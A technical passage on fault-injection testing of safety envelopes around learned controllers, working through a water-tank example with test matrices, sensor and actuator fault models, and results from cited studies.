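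Random selection has no such fixed gaps, and its results can later be used to estimate how often the envelope works. But it can miss rare failures. If one combination in 1,000 is dangerous, 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and 3,000 runs still have a 5% chance.

Search-based selection uses the result of each run to choose the next. The search needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure. For the tank, this could be 3.0 m minus the highest true level. A run that peaks at 2.95 m would then score 0.05 and look more promising than one that peaks at 2.90 m and scores 0.10. A pass or fail result could not guide the search until a run happened to fail.

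Reinforcement learning can run the search by rewarding a program for bringing the system closer to failure. *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-based Fault Injection* (Moradi, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) reports that this found the first critical fault in a simulated cruise control sooner than random injection did. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil extended the work to automatic emergency braking. In the cruise control, their program could change the speed signal at every step of the simulation, and it earned more reward as the gap to the car in front shrank. They tried five learning algorithms and three kinds of reward, and gave random injection about the same computing time.

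With standard settings, the learned search found ten critical faults in the cruise control and one in the braking system, while about 70,000 random runs found none in either. After the researchers tuned the learning algorithms, the search found ten in the cruise control and six in the braking system, while about 450,000 random runs found one and three, respectively.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of learning, because the random method drew a new false value at every step. In the cruise control, with steps of a tenth of a second, this produces rapid noise and almost never a steady error. The chance that all 100 draws in a ten-second period fall in the upper half of the range is about 1 in 10³⁰. A random method that drew one bias and held it for ten seconds would have been a fairer baseline and closer to how a real gauge fails.

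Learned search also has inherent limits. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil note that a search that finds no fault does not prove that none exists. Because the search concentrates on dangerous faults, the share of its runs that end in failure can't be used to estimate how well the envelope would perform in service.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) compared other ways of choosing tests in *EAST*. They injected eight kinds of fault into two learned controllers for simulated robot arms, which performed six tasks such as handing over a block. Some faults apply only to certain tasks or controllers, which left 74 possible combinations of fault, task and controller. They gave each method 600 tests, spread over five repetitions.

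| Method | Combinations tested in each repetition | Valid runs that broke a safety requirement | Distinct kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned selection (EAST) | 74 | 35% | 27 |
| Random choice among valid faults | 59 to 63 | 36% | 39 |
| First applicable fault | 12 | 41% | 8 |

The simplest method had the highest failure rate but kept finding the same few failures, so a high failure count is weak evidence of a good campaign. Random selection found more kinds of failure than planned selection, even though planned selection covered every combination. For a plant, these results favour a planned set of runs that covers every fault and injection point, with random runs added to vary the details.

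### From simulation to the plant

Engineers normally start in simulation, where they can inject any fault the model can represent. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from the vehicle-industry standards association ASAM, says this stage is suited to checking fallback modes and other reactions to faults. If the model does not include a component, engineers can inject only the effect they expect its failure to have. They also can't test in simulation how the hardware withstands physical stress.

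In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control hardware runs against a simulated plant. Engineers can overload the processor, unplug a network cable or cut the power, and check whether the projection still meets its deadline.

The NRC report describes a campaign close to this stage, in which researchers injected faults into a digital controller for a nuclear plant's feedwater while another computer supplied it with recorded plant data. Recorded data does not change in response to the controller's commands, so this set-up can show whether the controller detects a fault but not whether the water level would have stayed within its limits. Building the automatic injection system and connecting it to the controller took almost eight months, about half of the whole effort.

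The last stage is a supervised test on the real plant, with the independent shutdown system in service and an operator ready to intervene. The safest faults to inject are those that move the plant away from danger. For example, a gauge that reads too high makes the tank's envelope close the inlet early. Forcing a trip while the tank level is low is also harmless and shows whether the real valve closes.

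Engineers can test some of the more dangerous faults by temporarily lowering the limits. If they lower every limit on the tank by 1 m, the envelope has to keep the level below 2.0 m, and if it fails, there is still a metre of empty tank above that level. Even if the gauge freezes at 1.5 m with the inlet fully open, the operator has 150 seconds to stop the test before the tank overflows. This works because the tank behaves the same way at every level. A reactor may behave differently at a lower temperature, so testing it with lowered limits would be less informative.

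### Checking that the fault took effect

If an injection silently fails, the run looks the same as one in which the envelope handled the fault perfectly. Tian and colleagues therefore counted a run as valid only if the records showed that the change had reached its target, for example that the object had moved or the command had changed. In their comparison of selection methods, 85 of the 600 planned EAST tests produced no valid result. Counting those as passes would have lowered the failure rate from 35% to 30%.

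A fault can also take effect without creating the danger the engineers meant to test. For example, changing the timing of a robot's handover makes no difference if the run ends before the handover. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues ran 1,600 tests, 200 for each kind of fault. All the faults took effect, but only 1,230 runs reached the intended hazard, of which 699 broke a safety requirement and 531 did not. In the other 370 runs, the robot failed at its task without doing anything unsafe.

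These numbers show how much the choice of denominator matters. In 56% of all the runs, the robot broke no safety requirement. Among the runs that met the hazard, the figure was only 43%. (The experiment tested the learned controllers themselves, without a safety envelope, so neither figure indicates how well an envelope would work.)

The researchers paired each of the 1,600 runs with two others. In one, the injection software ran but changed nothing, and none of these control runs produced a false report of a safety failure. However, the researchers counted a run as a safety failure only if the robot met the intended hazard. The control runs therefore show that the software does not attribute failures to a fault that never happened, but they do not show how often the robots behave unsafely without a fault. A plant's control runs should record every breach of a limit, whatever the cause.

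The other paired run was a replay with the same settings and random numbers. All 1,600 replays showed the same safety-relevant behaviour as the originals. Engineers can use replays to repeat a failure while they look for its cause, and later to check whether a repair has worked.

Tian and colleagues also recorded safety separately from task success. In the comparison of selection methods, 281 runs completed the task but broke a safety requirement. In one of them, the fault changed the instruction from putting a container on a plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot released an object in the wrong place, then finished the original task. A plant could similarly end a run with a normal level and good product after crossing a limit for a few seconds, so the pass rule has to apply to every moment of the run.

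They fixed the tests, their order and the random numbers before the first run, so early results could not influence later tests. Engineers running a search-based campaign cannot fix the list of tests in advance, but they can still fix the scoring rule, the number of runs and the conditions for a pass.

The equipment that injects the faults can also disturb the system. In the NRC feedwater campaign, the researchers injected ten false values into each of 240 variables, 2,400 injections in all. They excluded 155 runs as invalid because the main processor had not started properly. They also excluded 752 injections that produced no response, often because the program overwrote the false value before it could do any harm. Of the remaining 1,493 faults, the controller recovered from 1,462, and the system recovered from another 30 after the main processor failed. Neither the main nor the backup processor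 detected the last fault.

The controller also had a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that detects a stalled processor. Injections paused the processor for about 150 milliseconds on average, and occasionally for more than 500, long enough to trip the watchdog. The researchers switched the watchdog off, so they could not tell whether it would have caught the one undetected fault. A control run that pauses the processor without changing any value can reveal this kind of interference before the campaign begins.

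### A test matrix for the tank

The matrix below applies these steps to the tank. A script replaces the learned controller and requests a fully open inlet in every cycle, the worst request it can make. Each run starts at a level of 2.5 m. Without a fault, the level reaches 2.9 m after 40 seconds and stays there, because the projection reduces the inflow to match the outflow. The gauge reads to the nearest centimetre, the monitor trips on any reading above 2.9 m, and the fallback closes the inlet at once. Four minutes per run is enough because the script causes any overflow quickly. In every run, the true level must stay below 3.0 m and the rule in the last column must hold.

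| Fault | Size | Start and duration | Expected response | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control run) | None | None | Level settles at 2.90 m | Monitor does not trip |
| Gauge reads low | 0.05 m | From the start, permanent | No layer reacts, and the level settles at 2.95 m | Level no higher than 2.95 m |
| Gauge freezes briefly | Stays at 2.50 m | From the start, 30 s | Level reaches 2.80 m, then normal control resumes | Monitor does not trip |
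| Gauge freezes for good | Stays at 2.50 m | From the start, permanent | Overflow after 50 s, unless a new check detects the frozen reading | Inlet closes within 40 s |
| Network delays the reading | 10 s | From the start, permanent | Overflow after 50 s, unless the software rejects old readings | Inlet closes within 40 s |
| Learned controller's output is not a number | Every proposal | When the level reaches 2.80 m, 20 s | Fallback closes the inlet | Level no higher than 2.90 m |
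| Projection returns no answer | Every cycle | When the level reaches 2.80 m, 20 s | Fallback closes the inlet | Level no higher than 2.90 m |
| Outlet partly blocked | Outflow falls to 0.01 m³/s | After 60 s, permanent | Level reaches 2.95 m and the monitor trips | Level no higher than 2.95 m |
| Inlet valve sticks | Inflow stays at 0.03 m³/s | When the level reaches 2.80 m, permanent | Monitor trips at 2.95 m, but the fallback cannot close the inlet | A separate shut-off valve closes less than 10 s after the trip |
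| Fallback acts late, with the outlet partly blocked | 5 s late, outflow 0.01 m³/s | After 60 s, permanent | Level peaks at about 2.98 m | Inlet closes within 6 s of the trip |

Engineers can use the matrix to find design flaws before the first run. Simple arithmetic predicts an overflow if the gauge freezes permanently or its reading arrives 10 seconds late, because the envelope in the previous section checks for neither. Handling the stuck valve requires a shut-off valve, which the original design did not include. Engineers should add the missing checks and the shut-off valve first, then run the tests to see whether they work.

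The duration of the projection fault also matters, because a short fault can miss a defect. Suppose the software repeats its last command whenever the projection returns no answer. If the fault lasts only one cycle, the repeated command raises the level from 2.80 to 2.90 m, just as the correct command would have, and the run passes despite the defect. If the fault lasts a second cycle, the level reaches 3.0 m and the defect is exposed.

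Once every test in the matrix passes, engineers can put the learned controller back in place of the script and increase the size of each fault until the envelope fails. For a gauge that reads low, the level should settle at 2.9 m plus the error, so the tank should overflow when the error reaches 0.10 m. If it overflows with a smaller error, the software does not match its design.

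## What do sensor faults reveal about the envelope?

When a sensor is faulty, every layer of the envelope can run as designed while the plant exceeds its limit, because the calculations, though correct, start from a wrong reading. Injecting sensor faults shows how large an error the margins can absorb and which errors the software can detect.

### Six kinds of sensor fault

Most campaigns use faults from a set of six. The table lists the four already written as equations, adds dropout and noise in the same notation, and gives a typical physical cause of each fault.

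| Fault | Reading | Typical physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | *x*(*t*) + *b* | A wrong zero point after maintenance |
| Drift | *x*(*t*) + *r*(*t* − *t*₀) | Deposits on the sensor or ageing electronics |
| Frozen reading | *x*(*t*₀) | A jammed float or a blocked pipe to a pressure gauge |
| Dropout | No value | A broken wire or a lost network message |
| Added noise | *x*(*t*) + *η*(*t*), where *η* is random | Waves, bubbles or electrical interference |
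| Delay | *x*(*t* − *τ*) | A congested network or heavy smoothing |

*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) models sensor drift by steadily shrinking a simulated aircraft's sensor reading until it reaches zero. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) uses a random walk, in which the error wanders up and down and can partly cancel itself. Steady drift suits the tank better, and it should run downwards because only a gauge that reads low makes the projection admit too much water.

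The effect of a dropout depends on what the software substitutes for the missing value. If it substitutes zero, the tank looks empty and the projection permits full inflow. If it repeats the last reading, the dropout has the same effect as a frozen reading. The simplest sensor-based controller in Saad Saoud's simulation keeps its previous action instead. If that action was to open the inlet fully, the level would rise by 0.1 m with every missing reading.

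### How a wrong reading moves the limit

The safety condition has to hold for the true state of the plant, but the controller can only calculate with an estimate of it, as *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) puts the problem. Suppose the tank's gauge reads low by *b*, so that the reading is *y* = *h* − *b*. The projection enforces *y* + 5(*u* − 0.02) ≤ 2.9. Replacing *y* with *h* − *b* gives

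*h* + 5(*u* − 0.02) ≤ 2.9 + *b*

The projection still enforces a limit, but the limit is too high by *b*. If the learned controller keeps requesting more water, the reading settles at 2.90 m and the true level at 2.9 + *b*, so any bias above 0.1 m overflows the tank. The monitor trips only on readings above 2.9 m, so it does nothing, and the log contains no violation.

Drift has the same effect, but more slowly. If the gauge falls behind by 1 cm an hour, the true level at the limit climbs by 1 cm an hour and uses up the margin in ten hours, so a four-minute run would pass. Engineers can inject a faster drift or start the run with the error already in place. While the level is changing, a delay acts as a bias equal to the delay multiplied by the rate of change. At full inflow, a 10-second delay makes the gauge read 0.1 m low.

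A frozen reading is more dangerous because its error keeps growing. The projection keeps permitting whatever inflow was safe at the frozen level, so the time available depends on where the gauge sticks:

| Gauge freezes at | Rise permitted per cycle | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 m | 0.10 m | 50 s |
| 2.80 m | 0.10 m | 20 s |
| 2.86 m | 0.04 m | 35 s |
| 2.89 m | 0.01 m | 110 s |
| 2.90 m | None | Never |

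The worst level for the gauge to freeze at is 2.80 m, the highest at which the projection still permits full inflow. A check that needs 40 seconds to close the inlet could pass a test campaign that freezes the gauge only at 2.50 m, even though a freeze at 2.80 m leaves only 20 seconds.

Unlike a bias, noise does not stay hidden. If the gauge has random errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm, nearly half the readings near the limit come out above 2.9 m, and the monitor soon trips, which reduces production.

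### Sweeping for the threshold

When engineers increase the bias from run to run, they have to judge each result by the simulator's true level, because the reading looks normal throughout. Starting from 2.5 m with a script that always requests full inflow, the tank should give these results:

| Gauge reads low by | Final reading | Final true level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 m | 2.90 m | Pass |
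| 0.04 m | 2.90 m | 2.94 m | Pass |
| 0.08 m | 2.90 m | 2.98 m | Pass |
| 0.10 m | 2.90 m | 3.00 m | Fail |
| 0.12 m | 2.88 m | 3.00 m, overflowing | Fail |

Bisection finds the failure threshold more quickly than fixed steps. If the tank passes with no bias and fails at a bias of 0.2 m, five runs that each test the midpoint of the remaining range narrow the threshold to a range of about 6 mm. At that scale the gauge's rounding matters, because it reads to the nearest centimetre. Some starting levels could therefore produce an overflow at a bias of only 0.095 m even if the software has no defect.

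A plant with many instruments needs a more efficient search. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested learned controllers on a simulated paper machine with 18 sensors, varying noise, delay and drift together. They used a statistical model to choose each new run, favouring conditions that were near the boundary between success and failure and likely to occur in service. The method needed 152 runs, compared with 400 for a grid or random sample, and 4.4% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 8.6%. When the evidence was unclear, the plant kept its conventional controller. The tests evaluated only whole controllers, so they do not show how a projection layer would perform under the same faults.

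The size of the injected error matters as much as the number of runs. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* that random errors in the observations of learned vehicle controllers mostly have negligible effects. They trained a second program to choose the most disruptive errors and limited their size, on the grounds that larger errors would be easy to detect. By the same reasoning, the most informative bias for the tank is the largest one that passes the plausibility checks.

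### An experiment with robot arms

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) injected position errors into a safety filter around learned controllers for simulated robot arms. The controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. Before each sequence runs, the filter simulates it from a copy of the simulator's current state. If the filter predicts a violation, such as pushing an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, it simulates 15 alternative sequences and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries two fallback motions that lift the arm.

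With exact positions, the filter raised one controller's share of safe runs by 11.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 23.5 points (from 70.5% to 94.0%) on a second. Bolla then shifted the reported position of every object the robot was not touching by a random horizontal distance at each decision. A median error of 3.18 mm, well under the 5 mm limit, removed 70% of the safety gain on the first set. It removed 34% on the second, although the uncertainty there was large enough that the true loss could have been zero. Part of the loss resembled the case of the tank's silent gauge, because a misplaced object could appear to have moved more than 5 mm already, and the filter could then no longer flag a new violation.

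The errors harmed the choice of a safe alternative much sooner than they harmed detection. At a median error of 2.35 mm on the first set, the filter still recognised dangerous proposals with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when it had to pick a safe alternative, it succeeded in only 61% of cases, compared with 100% for exact positions and 28% for a random choice. This suggests that a plant monitor with a simple fallback may tolerate more sensor error than a layer that has to find a good correction, though the inference is tentative because Bolla's filter selects among proposals and does not project them.

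Bolla also replaced the random errors with those of a program that estimates positions from camera images. For objects the robot was supposed to leave alone, its median error was only 0.56 mm, but one estimate in ten was wrong by more than 3.4 mm. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 percentage points smaller with this program than with random errors of about the same median. The program's errors were larger for the objects involved in the task, and at 25% of decisions they made the filter see a violation that had not happened. A campaign that injects only the typical error from an instrument's data sheet could therefore give too favourable a result. (The random errors changed at every decision, so that part of the experiment resembles noise more than a constant bias.)

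Evidence from process control is thinner, partly because researchers often give the safety check perfect information. The gate in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) copies the exact state of a simulated distillation column and simulates the next 30 minutes. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) also uses an exact-state simulator, for a standard simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process. It leaves estimating the state from measurements to future work. Neither result shows what would happen if a gauge stuck.

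### When every layer reads the same gauge

The tank's learned controller, projection and monitor all use the same gauge, so one frozen reading disables all three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a failure in state estimation can disable both a learned controller and its safeguards. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about a filter that shares a corrupted camera stream with the planner, and asks developers to report which sensors their safeguards depend on.

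If a safe state and an unsafe one give the same readings, a monitor has to respond to both in the same way. It will either interrupt a safe plant or miss a dangerous one, and better software cannot always solve this problem.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out how many sensors a monitor needs to avoid this dilemma. It studies a mobile-phone network in which an attacker can falsify some measurements, and its proof assumes the others are noise-free. A monitor that doesn't intervene until the plant is actually near danger can protect it against *q* false sensors only if the readings would still determine the plant's state after any 2*q* of them were removed.

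For one false gauge, *q* = 1, so the tank needs three gauges. If there are only two, and one reads 2.50 m and the other 2.95 m, either could be wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the readings. If only one gauge can be wrong, a third reading of 2.95 m shows that the 2.50 m reading is false. The proof covers the worst case, in which a false sensor may give any value. Random faults rarely produce exactly the readings a safe plant would give, but a gauge that freezes while the level is steady does so until the level changes.

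Al-Eryani also found two ways to reduce the requirement. The first is to have the monitor determine only which side of the safety boundary the plant is on, rather than the whole state. In the tank, a float switch at 2.95 m that directly closes the inlet valve would be enough, even though it cannot measure the level. The second is to add sensors that the attacker cannot influence. In a model network with six cells, three such sensors raised the number of false measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six. In a plant, the nearest equivalent is an instrument with its own power, wiring and connection to the vessel. Safety standards formally require this kind of independence.

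If the tank has only two gauges, the monitor can still use the higher reading and trip when it exceeds 2.9 m. This prevents an overflow as long as one gauge is accurate, but any gauge that fails high will stop production.

### Testing the remedies

Plausibility checks are the simplest remedy. A range check rejects a reading of 7 m in a 3 m tank. A jump check rejects a change of more than 0.1 m in one cycle, which is physically impossible in this tank. Saad Saoud's building controller uses both. It rejects carbon dioxide readings outside 380 to 5,000 parts per million and jumps of more than 800 parts per million. In the tank, neither check catches a bias of 0.08 m or a frozen reading.

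These checks matter even more if the software keeps learning in service, because a false reading can have a lasting effect on the trained model. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system whose temperature forecaster learns from every five-minute cycle. Five successive checks handle missing, out-of-range and non-numerical values and limit how far one cycle can change the model. A separate rule allows each valve command to change by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, which also limits the harm from a single false reading. Closing a fully open valve therefore takes 50 minutes, so such a rule would be useless for the tank. The hotel's learned controller has so far only given advice and has not moved the valves.

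A mass balance can catch many of the faults that pass a range check. In each cycle, the software compares the change in the reading with the change the flows should have caused:

residual = (*y*ₖ − *y*ₖ₋₁) − 5(*u*ₖ₋₁ − 0.02)

*BALLAST* (2026) includes a mass-balance check in a shield around a learned agent that defends an industrial control system. The check raises an alarm when the sensors agree with the simulated plant but the mass balance does not close.

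Suppose the tank's monitor trips when a residual exceeds 0.05 m in either direction. If the gauge freezes at 2.80 m during full inflow, the first residual is −0.10 m and the monitor trips after one cycle. But if the gauge freezes at 2.86 m, the projection lets the level rise only 0.04 m per cycle, so every residual is too small to trip the monitor, and the tank overflows after 35 seconds. A monitor that adds up the residuals of the last six cycles fixes this and closes the inlet at 2.94 m. A test at 2.80 m alone would have missed the defect.

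A constant bias still goes undetected because it cancels out when the software subtracts one reading from the next. Lowering the trip threshold does not catch it and makes nuisance trips more likely, since rounding, flow errors or a partly blocked outlet also disturb the balance. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reports a similar problem in a model of a heating and cooling system, which reliably detected a degraded temperature sensor only when the noise exceeded ±2.0°C.

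Estimates from other sensors can temporarily replace a suspect reading. The tank's software could calculate the level from the inflow and outflow, but small flow errors add up. If the outflow measurement is wrong by 1%, the estimated level drifts by 1 mm per cycle, and the error uses up the margin in about 17 minutes. That is long enough for a controlled shutdown, but not for normal operation.

Relying on other sensors also shifts the vulnerability from one output to another. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulated four connected tanks and falsified one level sensor after 125 seconds. A controller redesigned to make more use of the other sensors protected one of its two outputs better than the original did, but left the other more vulnerable.

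**Median voting** uses the middle reading of three gauges. If one gauge fails, however badly, the median still falls within the range of the two accurate readings. The method requires buying and maintaining two extra gauges but hardly affects production.

Bozzano and colleagues use a different voting rule in their aircraft model. If exactly two sensors agree within a tolerance, the voter outputs their average. If all three agree or all three disagree, it outputs the average of all three. With a tolerance of 0.10 m, a tank gauge that reads 0.09 m low would still count as agreeing, and the result would be 0.03 m too low, whereas the median would be correct. The published rule also doesn't cover readings such as 2.80, 2.88 and 2.96 m, where the middle one agrees with both others but they disagree with each other. Engineers who adopt the rule should decide what the voter does in that case, and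 inject that combination.

Bozzano and colleagues inject faults into one, two or all three sensors. Fault injection at a plant needs to cover the same range, because voting fails when most of the gauges share an error. For example, three pressure gauges calibrated for cold water would all underestimate the water level by almost 4% at 95°C, enough to overflow the tank.

Taking the median of a sensor's recent readings can be harmful. Saad Saoud compared controllers that used sensor readings with one that knew the true carbon dioxide level. Using the median of the last three readings from one sensor raised the share of differing decisions from 2.59% to 6.31%, with no meaningful benefit. In the tank, this filter would cause an overflow even without any fault. While the level rises steadily, the median of the last three readings is always one cycle old, which is equivalent to a 10-second delay.

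Without the filter, Saad Saoud's controller made 7.00% of its decisions differently when drift was eight times the normal level, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. This is reassuring for comfort, which depends on long averages, but one wrong decision when a tank is at its limit can be enough to exceed it.

**Wider margins** allow for a known maximum error. If the gauge can be wrong by at most *e*, the projection enforces *y* + *e* + 5(*u* − 0.02) ≤ 2.9. With *e* = 0.05 m, the true level stays at or below 2.9 m despite any such error. But when the gauge is accurate, the level can reach only 2.85 m, so the plant gives up 0.1 m³ of storage every day, even if the error never occurs.

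*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) generalises this idea. In symbols, an ordinary control barrier function *B* requires d*B*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*B*), where *α* is an increasing function. The measurement-robust version requires

d*B*/d*t* − (*a*₁ + *a*₂‖*u*‖) ≥ −*α*(*B*)

with every term calculated from the estimated state. The deductions *a*₁ and *a*₂ depend on the largest possible error, and the second grows with the size of the action. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined the method with backup controllers and tested it on a Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends such guarantees to systems that also have limits on their actuators.

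All these guarantees depend on the error bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a condition that keeps the plant within its original limits when errors are small and within a larger region when errors are larger, which is useful only if that region is still safe. The error of a frozen gauge has no fixed bound, so no reasonable margin covers it.

Another approach is to list the possible sensor faults and choose an action that is safe under all of them. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) develops this method but notes that such an action may not exist. Suppose the tank must also stay above 0.5 m to protect a pump, and its two gauges read 2.95 m and 0.45 m. No inflow is safe in both cases, because it must be at most 0.01 m³/s if the first gauge is right and at least 0.03 m³/s if the second is. *Barrier Certificate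 based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) removes conflicting sensors before calculating the action, but this requires enough other sensors to identify the false one.

The next table shows the highest true level reached with each remedy under the same faults. The balance check sums over six cycles, and each run starts at 2.5 m with a request for full inflow.

| Injected fault | Mass balance, one gauge | Median of three gauges | Margin widened by 0.05 m, one gauge |
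|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 m | 2.90 m | 2.85 m |
| One gauge 0.12 m low | Overflow | 2.90 m | 2.97 m |
| One gauge frozen at 2.50 m | 2.60 m, then trip | 2.90 m | Overflow |
| One gauge 10 s late | 2.60 m, then trip | 2.90 m | 2.95 m, then trip |
| All gauges 0.12 m low | Overflow | Overflow | 2.97 m |
| All gauges frozen at 2.50 m | 2.60 m, then trip | Overflow | Overflow |

A plant with only one gauge can handle every fault in the table by combining the mass balance with the wider margin. A slow drift can still cause an overflow once the error reaches 15 cm, so the envelope also depends on the maintenance schedule. If the gauge drifts down by 1 cm a month, a yearly calibration would find the error at 12 cm, before the tank could overflow. With the original margin, the tank could overflow after ten months.

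## What happens when an actuator saturates, slows or sticks?

A projection can calculate the right command from an accurate reading and still fail to protect the plant, because the plant responds to what the valve does, not to the software's command. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while, according to the NRC, control-room instruments showed that it was closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, counts the lack of a position indicator on that valve among the root causes, and notes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

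### Commanded and delivered actions

Let *u*ₖ be the inflow that the tank's software commands in cycle *k*, and *v*ₖ the inflow that the valve delivers. The projection treats the two as equal. Five common limits and faults separate them:

| Limit or fault | Delivered inflow | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | *v*ₖ cannot go below a minimum or above a maximum | A leaking valve that passes 0.025 m³/s when closed raises the level by 0.025 m per cycle |
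| Rate limit | *v*ₖ can differ from *v*ₖ₋₁ only by a fixed amount | Too much water enters while the valve is closing |
| Stuck actuator | *v*ₖ keeps the value it had when the fault began | At 0.03 m³/s, the level rises from 2.9 to 3.0 m in 20 s |
| Lost effectiveness | *v*ₖ = *ηu*ₖ, with 0 < *η* ≤ 1 | Less water enters than the software expects |
| Added delay | *v*ₖ = *u*ₖ₋₁ for a delay of one cycle | Full inflow continues for a cycle too long, and the level goes from 2.9 to 3.0 m |

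An actuator at either of the first two limits is saturated. Every valve has these limits, and they count as faults only when they are tighter than the designers assumed.

A loss of effectiveness cannot make this tank overflow, because its valve only adds water. The fault is dangerous when the actuator removes something. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a reactor in which a worn pump can no longer draw off enough liquid, so the level drifts. Software can compensate at *η* = 0.5 by doubling the command, but only until the pump reaches full speed. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025), Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh trained a neural controller for a spacecraft on faults of this kind, with random severities and start times. Their range of severities excludes *η* = 0, so a test campaign that copied it would need extra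 runs for an actuator that fails completely.

Friction makes a valve stick only some of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) tests a learned controller with a valve that stays still until the command differs from its position by more than a threshold, then stops slightly short of the command. Suppose the tank's valve has a threshold of 0.004 m³/s, stops 0.002 m³/s short, and is delivering 0.023 m³/s when the level reaches 2.9 m. The projection commands 0.020 m³/s, but the valve does not move, and the level rises to 2.915 m. The next command, 0.017 m³/s, is far enough from the valve's position to move it to 0.019 m³/s. The level then begins to fall and the tank is safe, but the monitor trips. Projection is more exposed to this fault than action replacement because it makes the smallest correction it can, and friction blocks small corrections.

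### A valve that closes slowly

Suppose the valve can close by only 0.005 m³/s per cycle, but the projection still assumes it can close completely. The learned controller keeps commanding full inflow.

| Time | Level | Commanded inflow | Delivered inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.800 m | 0.040 m³/s | 0.040 m³/s |
| 10 s | 2.900 m | 0.020 m³/s | 0.035 m³/s |
| 20 s | 2.975 m | 0.005 m³/s | 0.030 m³/s |
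| 30 s | 3.025 m | 0 | 0.025 m³/s |
| 40 s | 3.050 m | 0 | 0.020 m³/s |

Levels above 3.0 m are those the water would reach if the walls were higher. Every command was correct according to the projection's formula. The monitor trips at 2.975 m, but the fallback has to close the same slow valve, so the level follows the same path.

The valve should have begun to close earlier. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by *n* steps of 0.005 m³/s, the level rises further by

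5 × 0.005 × [(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + … + 1] = 0.0125 *n*(*n* − 1) m

If the valve starts fully open, *n* = 4 and the level rises a further 0.15 m. For the level to stop at 2.9 m, the valve must therefore start closing at 2.75 m. One more cycle of full inflow adds 0.1 m, so the projection can permit that cycle only up to 2.65 m, whereas the one-step formula permits it up to 2.8 m.

### Looking several cycles ahead

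Engineers could keep the one-step projection and lower its limit to 2.75 m. This is safe with the slow valve, but the level would then settle at 2.75 m, which loses 0.3 m³ of storage even when the valve is nearly closed and the tank could safely hold more. A predictive safety filter avoids this loss by planning several cycles ahead.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) requires every action in the plan to respect the actuator's limits, and the plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe. If the model is right, the filter can always form a plan in the next cycle by reusing the rest of the old one and adding an action that keeps the plant in the terminal set.

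For the tank, the terminal set could contain every state with a level of at most 2.9 m and an inflow of at most 0.02 m³/s. Five cycles are enough, one at full inflow and four in which the valve closes to 0.02 m³/s. If the level starts at 2.5 m, the filter allows full inflow until the level reaches 2.70 m. It then reduces the inflow to 0.0375 m³/s, and after that closes the valve at full speed. The level rises to 2.79, 2.85, 2.89 and finally 2.90 m, where it stays.

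Checks on learned controllers must also cover more than one step. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes that an action can pass a one-step check and still lead to a violation later. It defines a check that an action passes only if every possible next state also passes for the remaining steps.

Rate limits are easy to overlook because data sheets give a valve's range more prominence than its speed. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) simulates an aircraft whose control surfaces had enough range, but their speed determined whether the safety filter could find a solution. With an aggressive setting, the filter intervened late and drove the surfaces to their maximum speed. A gentler setting kept the aircraft safe without reaching that limit.

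### When no safe action exists

Adding the valve's speed to a one-step projection exposes the problem but does not solve it. With the level at 2.9 m and the valve fully open, the lowest inflow achievable in the next cycle is 0.035 m³/s, but the highest safe inflow is 0.020 m³/s. The projection is infeasible because no inflow meets both limits.

Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for plants with several actuators. They write the safety constraint as *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ ≥ *b*, where each *a* measures how much an actuator helps. A safe command exists if and only if

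*b* ≤ Σ max(*a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ,min, *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ,max)

The test moves every actuator as far as it can go in the helpful direction and checks whether the combined effect is enough. Each actuator's minimum and maximum come from its position limits or from what it can reach in one cycle, whichever is tighter.

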